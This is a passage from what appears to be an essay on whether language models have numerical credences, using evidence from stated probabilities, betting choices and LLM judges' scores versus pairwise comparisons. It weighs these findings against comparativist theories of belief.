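In the best models, the stated probability alone preserves over 90% of the predictive success, measured as improvement over guessing. Suppose a belief inferred from all the other answers ranked cases correctly 90% of the time, and one inferred from the stated probability alone did so 87% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the stated probability would capture 37 of the 40 points of improvement. This measure depends only on the order of the cases, but a second measure that accounts for the size of errors gave similar results.

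Decisions alone don't determine the scale of z in this model. Squaring the odds of every z and halving every β would leave all the predicted decisions unchanged, but it would turn a z of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) into about 0.06 (odds of 1 to 16). The paper sets the scale by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average.

Some of the results, however, depend on the scale. One set of prompts offered a bet that gained 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the claim was true and lost 1 point if it was false. A bet that gains 4 points is worth taking if the probability of winning is at least 1/5. GPT-5.6 Terra switched from declining to accepting at close to the probabilities that the stakes imply. Weaker models often required a higher probability for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. In the strongest models, the numbers both rank the cases and indicate which bets the model will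 accept.

This doesn't establish that a magnitude comes first inside the model. The model may write down a probability while reasoning and compare it with 1/5. In another experiment with two models, roughly half of the variation in the probabilities they stated for the same case depended on which line of reasoning they wrote. The number is therefore partly a product of the reasoning, not just a stored value that the model looks up. A single scale can also predict behavior without helping to produce it, as chess ratings do.

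### Hidden differences and unstable winners

Studies of models that judge quality offer evidence for both sides. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two responses even when it had given them the same score. Choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 21.1% for choosing by score. A comparativist could argue that the comparisons cannot come from the stated scores, since the comparisons contain information the scores lack.

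But the model might also compute quality finely and round it when asked for a score. Two responses worth 86 and 89 could both get 88, while a direct comparison would still favor the second. Among pairs with tied scores, GPT-5's accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Comparing two noisy magnitudes would produce this pattern. In *TrustJudge*, finer scoring removed some conflicts between scores and choices but left many, so rounding is probably only part of the explanation.

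Comparisons can also produce a winner between two answers that a model scores almost equally, and the winner can change when the comparison is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and score every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Both models still named winners, but on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the most common verdict. For over a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% did.

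Noisy magnitudes could explain these unstable verdicts, but the lack of any opinion could too, as with the flipped verdicts on essays. The order of the responses is another possible cause. For 21 of the 29 pairs, GPT-4o-mini usually favored response A, which Yagubyan describes as the response that came first.

Cues that barely affect a model's scores can still affect its direct comparisons. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to both ends of a clip barely changed the scores from one model, UniSRM, but it preferred the padded clip in only 6.9% of direct comparisons. Other models showed mixed effects or many ties. UniSRM's scores may be too coarse to reflect a slight preference against silence, or it may use different information when it compares clips. Only the second explanation would mean that the scores and choices come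 from different processes.

### What processing can show about credence

Comparativism could still be true even if a model always computed a magnitude before comparing two claims, because it concerns what a credence consists in, not the order in which a system computes things. Tournament software may seed chess players by reading their ratings, but those ratings only summarize past games. Similarly, a comparativist can say that an internal value counts as confidence, rather than as a measure of fame or willingness to answer, only because of how it leads the model to rank claims.

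Finding that a model compares claims without computing how confident it is in each would not settle the matter either. Numerical credences might still be the best explanation of its behavior as a whole, just as runners' times explain who won a race even if the judge saw the winner cross the line without timing anybody.

How much the internal evidence matters depends on the theory of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes Goldstein and Lederman's view that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On that view, we don't need to know how a model produces its answers, and the success of a single scale is direct evidence that the model has credences. The Minimal Assent Connection, which defines credence by token probabilities, doesn't depend on the internal process either. Evidence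 about processing matters more for Stefánsson's comparativism, because he holds that comparisons are psychologically real and numerical degrees of belief are not.

A comparativist can also accept that GPT-5.6 Terra's bets follow its stated probabilities. Taking a bet that is worthwhile only if a claim's probability is at least 1/5 is much like ranking the claim as at least as likely as drawing a particular ticket out of five. The stated probability may then only summarize many such comparisons with known chances. None of these studies looked for two models like Ann and Bob, whose comparisons match but whose bets differ.

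None of them changed a model's confidence in one of two claims while it was comparing them, either. Researchers could do this with Kumaran and colleagues' method, and record the model's choice, its stated confidence and the bets it accepts. If all three changed together, and the model also favored the claim more when comparing it with other claims, a shared magnitude would be the best explanation. If only the one choice changed, the comparison would seem to have a separate source. A change in the bets without a change in any comparison, including those with lottery tickets, would trouble comparativists most, because the magnitude would then affect the model's behavior in a way that its confidence ordering could not explain.
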